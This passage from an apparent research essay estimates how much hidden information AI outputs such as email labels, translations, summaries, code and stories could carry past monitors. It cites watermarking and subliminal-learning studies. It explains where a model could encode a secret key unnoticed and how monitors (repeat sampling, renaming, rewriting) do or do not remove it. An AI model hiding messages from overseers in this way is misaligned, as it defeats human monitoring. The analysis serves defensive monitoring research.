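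Training may change how much of a model's entropy comes from choosing content rather than wording. Cheng and colleagues compared entropy per token with how much responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, and found a link nearly three times as strong in tuned models as in base models. Perhaps more of the entropy that remains after tuning comes from choosing what to say, which would leave less once the content is fixed. But at the same entropy and length, the tuned models' responses had a lower baseline of variety in meaning, so the result doesn't show how much entropy comes from content and how much from wording.

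Strict rules about what counts as a valid response reduce the total as well. For a 500-token text to be valid 90% of the time, each token must have about a 99.98% chance of being valid, if the risk is the same at every step. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show that this strictness concentrates probability on some of the valid tokens. The lost entropy adds up over the text, so a loss of 0.2 bits per token would remove 100 bits from a 500-token response.

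Usable capacity is the part of the capacity that a particular sender can exploit, so it depends on the sender as well as on the text and the monitor. An attacker who controls the server can use nearly all of the total entropy, or nearly all of the wording entropy if she has to keep the content unchanged. A person who only writes prompts can pick a task with high total entropy but may be able to use very little of it. A model that has to give a correct answer can hide information mainly in the wording, and it can use only part of the wording entropy because it doesn't control the random draw.

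In the dishes example, a model that could reliably control only the choice between two opening phrases would have a usable capacity of at most one bit out of a total of eight. Researchers cannot calculate usable capacity from the branching factor, so they have to test what each model can do. A more capable successor may use more of the eight bits.

### Watermarks as a test of the room

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's owner adds to its output so that a detector with the right key can recognise it. In a 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software divides the vocabulary into a favoured and a disfavoured list before each token, using a rule that depends on the previous token. It then slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens. The detector reconstructs the lists and counts the favoured tokens in the text.

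This works only where the model had a real choice. Suppose two candidate tokens are on opposite lists, and the software adds 2 to the score of the favoured one. That raises the favoured token's probability from 50% to 88% if both were equally likely, but only from 1% to 7% if the other token was almost certain.

Over 200 even choices, the detector would count about 176 favoured tokens on average instead of the usual 100, a difference of nearly 11 standard deviations. If the model was 99% sure of every token, and the leading token was equally likely to be on either list, the average count would be only 107. That is about one standard deviation above normal, which is too small a difference to prove anything.

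Watermarks and hidden messages therefore depend on the same choices in a text, so research on watermarks is useful for comparing tasks. *WaterSearch* (2025) identifies short texts and low-entropy texts as difficult to watermark, which correspond to a small $N$ and a small $B$ in $N \log_2 B$. *WaterMod* (2025) measures lower average entropy per token in maths and code than in ordinary prose, and attributes the difficulty of watermarking them to the shortage of plausible alternatives.

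*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) tests the 2023 watermarking scheme on several tasks. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts, the detector found the watermark in 92% of open-ended news passages but only 11% of translated paragraphs. A translation has to preserve the meaning of the original, whereas a continuation of a news story can vary in its events as well as its wording. The researchers used different models for the two tasks, so the task may not account for the whole gap.

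A text can have room for hidden information even when a watermark fails on it. Le and colleagues also built a watermark that works on whole sentences. The software samples complete candidate sentences, spreads the good ones evenly across regions of meaning, and keeps one that falls in a favoured region. On the same translated paragraphs, the detector found this mark every time. The translations had enough freedom for a reliable mark, but the older scheme had to choose each token before the rest of the sentence was written.

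A text that can carry a watermark may still be unable to hide a long message. Detecting a watermark means answering one yes-or-no question, using weak evidence combined from hundreds of tokens, while hiding a 128-bit key requires room for all 128 bits. Many watermarks also change the model's probabilities, and their designers mainly check that the text still reads well, but a monitor looking for hidden messages may check for exactly that kind of change. Watermarking results are therefore more useful for ranking tasks by how much room they give than for estimating how many bits each can hide.

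## Short answers, translation and summaries

When a company asks a model to sort its email or translate a contract, the request determines most of what the response will say. The model can hide a message only in the choices the request leaves open. A one-word email label leaves almost none, and a translation leaves mainly the wording.

### Labels and multiple-choice answers

A response that is one of $k$ options can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits. That is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, 2 bits for a four-option exam question and 4.3 bits for a list of 20 categories. It carries that much only if all the options are equally likely, which they normally aren't, because one of them is right.

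The model could hide the full 2 bits in every four-option exam answer only by choosing the option that encodes its message, regardless of the question. It would get about three in four questions wrong, and anyone with an answer key would notice. Extraction, which means copying details such as an invoice number from a document, is even easier to check because the document contains the answer.

A model that sorts emails into categories can hide information only in its labels for borderline cases, where a reviewer would accept more than one answer. If a customer complains about a late parcel and asks for a refund, either "delivery" or "refunds" would be acceptable. Suppose the model sorts 10,000 emails a day into four categories. The formula gives a maximum of 20,000 bits a day, but if only 2% of the emails have two acceptable labels, the model can hide at most 200 bits, enough for one 128-bit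 key. Sending the one-terabyte file that Rinberg and colleagues use as their example would take about 110 million years at that rate. If the model normally picks one of the two acceptable labels 80% of the time and the other 20%, the daily maximum falls to 144 bits.

The 2% is an assumption, but a monitor can test it by running the same items again. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes this check on UK police incident logs. The model classified each of 3,850 pieces of text five times at a temperature of 0.7, because the labels should vary between runs for borderline cases but not for clear ones.

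Repeat runs in other studies suggest that 2% may be too low. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older, small models that grade other models' answers. At a temperature of 1.0, they changed their verdicts 13.3% and 13.9% of the time. At zero, where the sampler should always take the most likely token, the rates were still 2.8% and 7.9%. For a newer model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro Thinking, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.80 between temperatures of 0 and 1. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.78 would mean that two runs disagreed on 11% of items.

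These rates measure how unsure the model is, not how many items have two acceptable answers. A model may be unsure about a question with one clear answer, where a reviewer could catch a wrong label. It may also choose "refunds" every time for an email that could equally go under "delivery". A reviewer would accept a switch to "delivery", but the switch would depart from the model's usual behaviour.

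Checking for wrong answers works best when accidental mistakes are rare. DeepSeek's median accuracy on the annotation task reached 82.6%, so a reviewer who checks 1,000 labels should expect about 174 errors, with a standard deviation of 12. If the model deliberately mislabeled another 1% of the items, the ten extra errors would be within normal variation. The same ten errors would be obvious in the work of a model that normally makes one mistake in a thousand.

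### Scores, explanations and layout

Many labelling tasks require other output besides a label, and this can leave much more room to hide information than the label does. In the annotation benchmark, models state their confidence in each answer so that researchers know which ones to recheck. If the model is well calibrated, this also helps a monitor find the borderline cases. But the confidence score is only loosely constrained. If every whole percentage from 81% to 85% is equally reasonable, the choice between them has 2.3 bits of entropy.

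For the 10,000 emails, the possible additions compare as follows.

| Part of the output | Assumption | Maximum bits per day |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 2% are even choices between two labels | 200 |
| Confidence score | Five equally likely values | 23,000 |
| One-sentence explanation | 20 tokens at a branching factor of 1.2 | 53,000 |
| Order of five fields | All 120 orders equally likely | 69,000 |

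The last figure is the least realistic. Models usually put the fields in the order the request gave, so the real entropy is close to zero and a shuffled record would look odd. The same is true of extra spaces and blank lines. However, a program that reads the records may ignore order and spacing, and then nobody would notice the change unless a monitor examined the raw text.

Odd formatting often has an innocent cause. In the annotation benchmark, the software had to retry or tidy up 3,418 of 36,998 predictions. DeepSeek's runs failed completely at a temperature of 1.5, and according to the benchmark, such failures came largely from invalid formatting.

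### Small signals added together

A single label carries very little information, but a model in training may learn from thousands of them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a small model write lists of numbers and another copy judge them. They told the judge that it loved a particular animal, such as cats. From every five lists, they labelled the one that these instructions made most likely as preferred and the one made least likely as rejected. After training on the labels, the writer favoured cats more than a control model did. When the researchers swapped the labels, it favoured cats less. The effect was weakest for pandas, and the main experiment relied on access to the judge's probabilities.

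The researchers count one bit per comparison, but choosing both the best and the worst of five lists can convey up to 4.3 bits, so their count somewhat understates the channel's capacity. Hiding information was also easier because no list of numbers was really better than another, which made every comparison a borderline case.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when the student received only a judge's scores for syllables or numbers the student had made up. The student's preferences moved towards the judge's preferred animal in 17 of 48 settings. In one group of six settings, the four clear shifts changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by roughly 4% to 18%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In both experiments, a preference passed through the judgments without any attempt to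 send a message, so neither experiment shows how many bits a judge could send deliberately.

### Why a translation has so many correct versions

Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to count the correct ways to translate a sentence. Annotators listed alternatives for each phrase, and software combined them. In one fragment, three ways of naming an approval rate and three ways of saying "almost" give nine versions, including "the approval level was practically zero". A choice among nine equally likely versions carries about 3.2 bits.

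For whole sentences, which averaged 24 words, the combined lists gave a median of 210 billion translations from Arabic and 850 billion from Chinese. If all of them were equally likely, the choice would have about 38 bits of entropy for Arabic and 40 for Chinese. Even these lists were incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu found that independent human translations differed from the closest version in the lists by an average of 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

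A language model would rarely write most of these versions. With a branching factor of 1.2, a 32-token translation has 8.4 bits of entropy, the same as a choice among about 340 equally likely versions. Yang and colleagues found that alignment training also narrows the choice in multilingual tasks and summaries, so a deployed assistant probably has far fewer options than the human maximum.

Some parts of a sentence also give a translator more choice than others. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) notes that a sentence has a huge number of good translations, yet a very small change can make one wrong. For example, a translator can replace "practically" with "almost" but can't change 1997 to 1979.

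Paraphrasing poses the same problem within one language, and one experiment shows that a paraphrase's wording can carry information that a check on its content misses. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. They discarded any paraphrase that another model did not rate as faithful, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. When that animal was the dolphin, the copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral paraphraser's output. The gap was still 18 points when every original sentence insulted dolphins.

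The effect was 11 points for eagles, only two or three for wolves and elephants, and unclear for owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports replicating it for tigers with Llama-3.1-8B. As with the judges, the paraphraser passed on a trait rather than a deliberate message.

### What to leave out of a summary

Writing a summary also requires deciding what to include. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this decision by asking for summaries of the same document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words and tracking which topics disappear from the shorter ones. A model that summarizes well should drop the least important information first.

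Any good summary includes the article's main point, so including it conveys nothing extra. The model has more freedom in choosing minor details, as it does in labeling borderline cases. If an article has eight equally minor details and the summary has room for three, there are 56 possible selections, which can encode up to 5.8 bits. The choice of wording can encode more.

Even with this extra freedom, a short summary can have less room in total than a translation of the full article.

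### Whole sentences and single tokens

In their January 2026 study of watermarks, Le and colleagues compared the variety of translations, summaries and open-ended text. Their models translated German sentences and paragraphs into English, summarised news articles, wrote short programs and continued news stories. They sampled 100 good outputs in each setting and converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then divided the space of possible meanings into regions and measured how evenly the outputs were spread across them. A higher "region entropy" means a more even spread.

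| Way of dividing the space | Translation | Summary | Open-ended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cuts | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of similar meanings | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.87 |
| Random cuts after subtracting the average meaning | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Open-ended text had the most even spread under all three methods, but the order of translation and summaries depended on the method. Good translations of one sentence have nearly the same meaning, so random cuts left most of them in one region. After the researchers subtracted what the translations had in common, the small remaining differences spread them almost as evenly as the news stories.

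These scores can't be converted into bits per token, and similar texts can still have plenty of entropy. In an example from Yang and colleagues, choosing between two equally likely near-synonyms provides a full bit, even though the resulting texts are almost identical. If a model has a 1% chance of writing something very different, that provides only 0.08 bits.

Watermarks that worked on whole sentences made better use of these small differences than token-by-token ones. Once a translation has begun with "The minister", a token-by-token scheme can no longer use versions that begin with "According to". Le and colleagues scored detection with F1, which combines how many marked texts a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct. On single translated sentences, the 2023 token-by-token scheme scored 46 out of 100 and their sentence-level scheme scored 77. On summaries, the scores were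 45 and 90.

Le and colleagues also argue that adding up the token entropies along one text tends to underestimate the entropy of the whole sentence. Suppose a model starts with "The minister" 90% of the time, which leaves 1 bit of further choice, and with "According to" 10% of the time, which leaves 8 bits. The choice of opening has 0.47 bits, so the total is

$$0.47 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 8 = 2.17 \text{ bits}$$

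A monitor that examines one translation will measure only 1.47 bits nine times out of ten, and 8.47 bits the tenth time. Yang and colleagues show that the average over many samples equals the true total, so the freedom to choose among whole sentences adds no bits beyond those already counted in the choice of tokens. A sender gains extra bits only if the meaning can also change. In *Semantic Steganography*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) report that an older small model could hide about 28 bits per sentence when the meaning could change, compared with two to four when only the tokens could vary.

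To estimate how much information a translation could hide, a monitor should sample several versions of it. A monitor that looks for suspicious tokens one at a time is harder to fix, because every token in an ordinary translation is plausible after the words before it, even if the sender chose that translation from several ordinary ones for a hidden reason. Choosing one of eight translations can convey 3 bits without any strange tokens. To have any chance of detecting this, the monitor has to look for patterns across many complete sentences.

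### What a reference text can reveal

A monitor with the source document can catch a changed date or an added name in a translation, and a false statement or a missing main point in a summary. The sender then has to rely on wording and, in a summary, on the choice of minor details. In *Translation-based steganography*, Grothoff, Grothoff and colleagues (2009) consider the monitor's lack of access to the source a security advantage for the sender.

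An independent translation helps much less. *Translation-based Steganography* (2005), an earlier paper by the same researchers, argues that a monitor's own translation would probably differ even from an honest one, so a difference reveals little. Dreyer and Marcu's results support this, since honest human translations differed noticeably from even the closest of billions of acceptable versions. A second summary has the same weakness because it may include different minor details for no particular reason.

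A monitor can learn more by having the same model translate the same source many times. Suppose the model chooses "practically" over "close to" 30% of the time in these runs, but the translations under review use "practically" in 50 of the 100 places where either would fit. The expected number is 30, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so the excess is very unlikely to be chance. On a page with only four such places, two uses of "practically" could easily be chance. If the sender controls the sampler and keeps every choice at its usual frequency, there will be no excess to find, however many reference translations the monitor collects.

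## Computer code

Programming languages have a strict grammar and a program has to do a particular job, so a model writing code can usually predict its next token with near certainty. But two programmers who solve the same problem rarely write the same text. They choose different variable names, explain different things in comments, put unrelated lines in a different order and use different libraries (collections of ready-made code), though their programs may behave identically.

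### Forced and free tokens in a short function

Suppose a user asks for a Python function named `average` that takes a list of prices and returns their mean. A model might write this:

```python
def average(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total += price
    return total / len(prices)
```

| Code | Forced or free |
|---|---|
| `def average(` | Forced by the request and the grammar |
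| `prices`, first use | Free: `values` or `items` would also work |
| `):` | Nearly forced, though some programmers add a note about the type of data |
| `total`, first use | Free: both the name and the decision to use a loop |
| `= 0` | Nearly forced |
| `for` | Nearly forced, because a total of zero needs something to add up |
| `price`, first use | Partly free, though `prices` makes it the obvious name |
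| `in prices:` | Forced |
| `total += price` | Mostly forced: `total = total + price` does the same thing |
| `return total / len(prices)` | Forced |

The three variable names appear eight times in all, but the model chooses each one only once, because after that it has to repeat the name exactly or the program breaks. A name that appears fifty times in a file therefore adds no more entropy than one that appears twice.

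The biggest choice comes at the start of the second line. If the model had written `return` there, it would probably have continued with `sum(prices) / len(prices)` and finished. Suppose it uses `sum` 80% of the time, a loop 15% of the time and Python's `statistics` library 5% of the time. That choice has about 0.9 bits of entropy, and the model has made it by the time it has written `total = 0`.

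Real code follows the same pattern. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites a finding that the hardest predictions cluster at the start of a new line, because that position determines the logic of what follows. In code that describes computer chips, *EARL* (2025) finds almost no entropy in closing words such as `endmodule` and more in words such as `if`, which control what the circuit does. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (Yu, Liu and Li, 2026) tested a small open model on several sets of programming problems and found that names and literal values, such as numbers and pieces of text, had higher average entropy than keywords, operators and brackets.

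### How much entropy generated code has

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) measured token entropy in kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers asked two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, to write seven standard operations in each of six programming languages. Average entropy per token was lower in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used GPU language, than in TVM IR, a much rarer notation (0.058 versus 0.099 for gpt-oss-120b, and 0.101 versus 0.160 for Qwen3-Coder-Next).

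Their formula contains a logarithm but doesn't give its base, so the entropy could be in bits (base 2) or nats (base e). One nat is about 1.44 bits. Nats are more likely because machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms.

| Model and language | Entropy per token | Ceiling for 1,000 tokens, if in bits | Ceiling for 1,000 tokens, if in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, CUDA | 0.058 | 58 bits | 84 bits |
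| gpt-oss-120b, TVM IR | 0.099 | 99 bits | 143 bits |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, CUDA | 0.101 | 101 bits | 146 bits |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, TVM IR | 0.160 | 160 bits | 231 bits |

Even in nats, these figures correspond to branching factors of only 1.06 to 1.17. A sender who could use all of the entropy would still need about 550 to 1,500 tokens of such code to hide a 128-bit key.

A rarer language probably doesn't give a sender as much extra room as the table suggests. Redko and colleagues interpret the higher entropy in TVM IR as a sign that the models are less familiar with it. In one group of their other tests, 88% of gpt-oss-120b's first attempts in CUDA compiled, compared with 48% in TVM IR. Some of the extra entropy may therefore come from uncertainty about which code is valid, and a token that stops the program from compiling is a poor place to hide information.

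The task matters as well as the language. The lowest of the 84 averages was 0.044, for a CUDA kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero. The highest was 0.243, for a more complicated calculation in a language called Triton. All of these programs were short and specialised, and the models were instructed to return only code. Because gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, it can choose a design in its trace before it starts the program, and any choices it makes there count towards the entropy of the trace, not the code.

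Models may also keep picking the same few options when the request leaves a choice open. Redko and colleagues let models choose the settings that divide a calculation among parts of the GPU. For matrix multiplication, just three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, whatever the size of the matrices. These settings don't affect the answer, but the models' most common choices made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than the best settings did.

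People also write code more predictably than prose. Cao and colleagues found that token frequencies fall off much faster in programming contest solutions than in stories or encyclopedia articles. On their fitted curves, the hundredth most common token is about 1,000 times rarer than the most common one in code, but only about 100 times rarer in prose. This comparison ignores context, so it doesn't give a figure in bits.

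*Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) takes context into account. It estimates the temperature at which a model's probabilities best fit human-written text, which was 0.92 for Python and 1.10 for jokes. A value below 1 means that the text was more predictable than the model's probabilities implied. But school maths problems scored 1.09, almost the same as jokes, so the method may not reliably show how much freedom a task allows.

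### Why watermarks struggle with code

The early papers on watermarking code are now history, since they tested small models that nobody would choose today, but the difficulty they identified remains. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, illustrated it with a loop that adds up an array:

```c
for (i=0; i<n; i++) sum+=array[i]
```

The first few tokens largely determine the rest, so a watermark either has no effect on such a line or damages it.

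Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Who Wrote this Code?*, responded with SWEET, a method that marks only the tokens whose entropy exceeds a threshold. They tested it on short Python problems with StarCoder, an open model that solved 33% of them without a watermark. When they allowed each watermark to reduce correct solutions by about a tenth, the older method identified 40% of the marked programs and SWEET identified 84%, with fewer than 5% false alarms. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, mathematically modelled a predictable 200-token text in which only 24 tokens exceed the threshold. They calculated that the older method's detector would miss at least 84% of such texts, and SWEET's detector 42%. Their own detector, which gives more weight to tokens with higher entropy, would miss 33%.

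Later work tested whether these marks survive ordinary editing. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) found that realistic changes to Python programs could easily make the marks undetectable. *RoCoMark* (2026) found that detection became less accurate for all four methods tested as the share of renamed variables rose. According to *MATRIX* (2026), one reason is that renaming may change the number of tokens in a name, for example from two to five, which disrupts a detector that works token by token.

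Removing comments can do even more damage. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) shows that this alone greatly weakens SWEET and the detector from Lu and colleagues. Both methods focus on high-entropy tokens, and comments probably contain a large share of these because they are ordinary prose.

Yu and colleagues report a similar result for a watermark that takes account of the programming language's grammar. They gave it a score from 0 to 1 that combines how well the programs worked with how reliably the detector found the mark. The score fell from 0.869 to 0.837 when they renamed variables, to 0.736 when they removed comments, and to 0.729 when they changed how the program writes true and false values. The last change probably alters much less text, so we can't tell from the scores how many bits the names or comments contained.

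### What tests, formatters and renaming remove

Automated tests reject programs that give wrong results, but they don't restrict how a model writes a program that passes. To remove that freedom, a monitor has to change the code itself, and it can do much of this automatically without changing what the program does.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Formatter | Spacing and line breaks, and sometimes the order of imported libraries | Names, comments and structure |
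| Comment removal | Comments | Names and structure |
| Automatic renaming | The choice of names inside the program | Structure, and any names that other programs depend on |
| Standardising equivalent expressions | Choices such as `a < b` or `b > a` | Algorithm, libraries and division into functions |

In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, Choi, Gao and Duan (2026) counted some of these choices in real files. They considered four styles for writing each variable name, such as `unit_price` or `unitPrice`, and eight pairs of equivalent expressions. Programs by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, averaged 109 lines and had room for about 92 bits in these choices, about 70% of it in naming styles. A formatter would remove none of the 92 bits, but standardising the naming style would leave fewer than 30.

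The 92 bits count possible changes, but the entropy of those choices is much lower. Python programmers normally write variable names in lower case with underscores. If a model does so 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other three styles, each name has about 0.1 bits of entropy instead of 2. The 32 variables in an average GPT-4.1 program would then provide about 3 bits instead of 64. A file that mixed all four styles would also look very strange. But the count leaves out comments and the words that make up each name, so the total entropy of a file could still exceed 92 bits.

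Renaming variables removes hidden information more reliably when it changes a larger share of the names. After Choi and colleagues renamed eight variables per file, their own watermark survived in 1.6% of the smallest files, which averaged 12 variables, and in 99.6% of the largest, which averaged 71. A monitor meant to remove information from names should therefore rename every variable it safely can.

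Having another model rewrite the program removes more watermarks. When Choi and colleagues had four capable models do this, the watermark survived in at most 1.6% of files. It survived in 33% of the files rewritten by GPT-3.5, an older model that often left some names or expressions unchanged. Rewriting seems to remove marks in the choice of tokens less completely. In *SWaRL* (2026), rewriting by two small models reduced the detection scores of two older watermarks by 11% to 17%.

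Choi and colleagues also prove that no watermark of their type can survive a rewriter whose output depends only on what the program does. But a real rewriter reads the original code and may keep its algorithm or its division into functions. Their watermark didn't use either of these, so its removal doesn't show that a rewrite would also remove information hidden in those larger choices.

There is good evidence that structure survives the simpler steps. For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 server programs from 20 models and trained classifiers to recognise which model wrote each one. The classifiers were still 91% accurate after software stripped out the comments and formatting, and 93% accurate on versions with systematically shortened names. The researchers attribute this accuracy to the programs' structure and the way data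 moves through them.

Variation between a model's own programs matters more than a recognisable habit, which carries no message by itself. Tihanyi and colleagues gave each model the same tasks ten times and, for three of the models, compared each model's programs with one another. On a scale where 1 means identical, the typical similarity between two programs was 0.16 to 0.29 for token sequences, about 0.6 for grammatical structure and 0.35 to 0.46 for data flow. Standardising names and formatting would remove many of the token differences but few of the differences in data flow.

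### Short functions and whole projects

Most of the watermarking experiments used short programming exercises with tests. The reference solutions to the three sets of problems in Lee and colleagues' main experiments average 57 tokens. If Redko and colleagues' figures are in nats and apply to these exercises, a solution of that length has between 5 and 13 bits of entropy. That is enough to pick one item from a list of a few dozen to a few thousand, but far too little to encode a cryptographic key.

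Longer programs have more room to hide information, though not always in proportion to their length. Among the human-written contest programs that Choi and colleagues examined, files in the largest group averaged 463 lines, 11 times the average of 42 in the smallest group, but their naming and expression choices provided only about six times as many bits.

A whole project requires decisions that a short exercise doesn't. Suppose a user asks for a website where neighbours can lend each other tools. The model has to choose a database, a web framework, the division into files, the names of the tables and the wording of every error message. Twenty independent decisions, each with four equally likely options, would have 40 bits of entropy. Reformatting and renaming would leave most of them unchanged, and a reviewer could rarely call any of them wrong. The real figure would be lower because the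 choice of framework often determines how the files are arranged. It could be much lower if models tend to pick the same frameworks, as they do with GPU settings.

A large project still has room to hide information mostly because it is long. At the rates Redko and colleagues measured, again assuming those rates are in nats, 100,000 tokens of code would have roughly 8,000 to 23,000 bits of entropy. This is a rough extrapolation from small GPU programs to a very different kind of code. The estimate also leaves out the user guide and other documentation, which are prose and probably have more entropy per token.

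A model has much less freedom when it edits an existing project than when it starts a new one. The variables already have names, the libraries are in place, and many teams have a style guide that settles the remaining details. Programmers also normally review the exact lines that changed. If a model fixes a one-line error in the tool-lending website and also renames thirty variables, the reviewer will see all thirty changes and can ask why it made them.

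## Stories, essays and other open-ended writing

A story only has to please its reader, whereas a program has to run and a translation has to match its source. A model asked for 500 words about a lighthouse keeper can choose both the plot and the wording. An essay gives the model a little less freedom because a reader can check its facts, but the model still chooses the arguments, the examples and their order.

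Open-ended requests are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sorted about 35,000 short English requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Three quarters had no single right answer, and more than half of those asked for creative content.

### How much entropy a story has

Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of stories at successive stages of one model's training. They used 11 plots written by people and capped each story at 1,024 tokens. Before any tuning, the branching factor was 4.05. Supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, cut it to 2.35. Preference tuning, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, cut it to 2.17. If 500 words take about 667 tokens, the figures convert as follows.

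| Stage of training | Branching factor | Bits per token | Bits in a 500-word story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4.05 | 2.02 | 1,350 |
| After supervised tuning | 2.35 | 1.23 | 820 |
| After preference tuning | 2.17 | 1.12 | 750 |

Even after both kinds of tuning, about 115 tokens of story have enough entropy for a 128-bit key. The same key would take roughly 550 to 1,500 tokens of GPU code at the rates Redko and colleagues measured. The two studies used different models and tokenizers, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is large and watermarking experiments support it. The story rate, about 1.1 bits per token, is close to the 1.15 that Gaure and colleagues found with an older Llama model.

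The effect of each stage depends on the model. In the smaller of two OLMo-2 models, supervised tuning reduced the branching factor by 42% and preference tuning reduced it by 21%. In the larger model, preference tuning had the bigger effect, at 26% compared with 15% for supervised tuning. The effect of preference tuning also depends on the method. Two common forms both ended at a branching factor of 2.17, while a third, which kept collecting new preferences on the model's latest answers, preserved more variety.

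More heavily tuned models may have much less room. At a branching factor of 1.2, a 500-word story would have only 175 bits.

An older experiment also found that tuning lowers entropy. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had two versions of a small Llama-2 model write a short background story for the head of a start-up. The average entropy of the five most likely tokens at each step was 1.48 bits in the base version and 0.96 bits in the tuned one.

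Tuning can make a model's text more predictable than human writing. Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of a model's own text with how unpredictable human text was to the same model. Base models' own text had higher entropy than the human text, while text from some of the largest tuned models had lower entropy.

### Different models, similar ideas

The estimate of 750 bits might seem far too high if aligned models all write much the same story. Jiang and colleagues made the best-known case that they do. They collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same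 company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and two from different companies both began a product description with "Elevate your iPhone with our".

In *NoveltyBench* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues found that 20 leading models of the time varied their answers much less than human writers did. Larger models often varied less than smaller ones from the same family. The test groups equivalent answers and counts the groups, as *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, so rewording an answer doesn't improve the score.

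A re-test in September 2026 weakened part of this evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its comparison, and these naturally have little in common. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Ordinary pairs of answers to one request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. But without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how unusual that sameness is.

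*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by people and by models. The human stories were replies to 44 prompts on an online forum for amateur writers, and ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, wrote stories for the same prompts. Annotators read a reference story and two others, and chose which of the two had the more similar narrative. When the reference came from one model, they chose another model's story over a person's 91% of the time. A larger automated comparison gave a similar result, with the human story the closer match in only 9% to 17% of cases.

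This is better evidence than the similarity scores because people and models answered the same prompts. It also covers more recent models. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in popular Chinese models, which tended to continue novels with a hero who sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs.

### Few ideas, many wordings

Stories can share a plot and still differ in nearly every sentence. Metaphors collected by Schaeffer and colleagues give a rough idea of how many bits a choice like the plot can carry. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Some responses offered several metaphors, but among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, or about 0.9 bits per response.

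Such a response would have 56 bits of entropy if it were 50 tokens long and had the same 1.12 bits per token as the tuned model's stories. The choice of comparison accounts for less than one of those bits. The rest come from how the model develops and words the comparison. For example, one response might describe the river wearing down stones, and another might describe it carrying off a hat.

Repetitive plots therefore only slightly reduce the room a story has for hidden information. If training narrows a model from 64 equally likely plots to four, the choice of plot carries 2 bits instead of 6, and the loss of 4 bits is small compared with the story's 750. The 750-bit figure already accounts for this repetition, because it uses a branching factor of 2.17 calculated from a tuned model's own probabilities, which reflect the model's habits.

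However, training narrows style as well as plot. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) compared story continuations by four versions of one OLMo model, from the base model to the fully tuned one. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a public website. Style varied less from story to story as training went on. Differences in style between the three sources were more than 90% smaller in the final model's continuations than in the human originals. Topic changes between sentences also became more regular, and neutral sentences replaced some of the conflict and surprise.

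Mohammadi found something similar in 200 short descriptions of the computer scientist Grace Hopper. The tuned Llama-2 model's descriptions fell into four groups, each with its own typical facts and sentence structures. When Mohammadi interrupted one with the words "She was not", the model soon returned to a familiar description.

These measures describe the overall character of a text. The amount of information a story can hide depends much more on freedom of wording than on freedom of ideas, because two stories in the same bland style can still differ in hundreds of small choices. A model can encode a message in those choices whether or not a reader would find them interesting.

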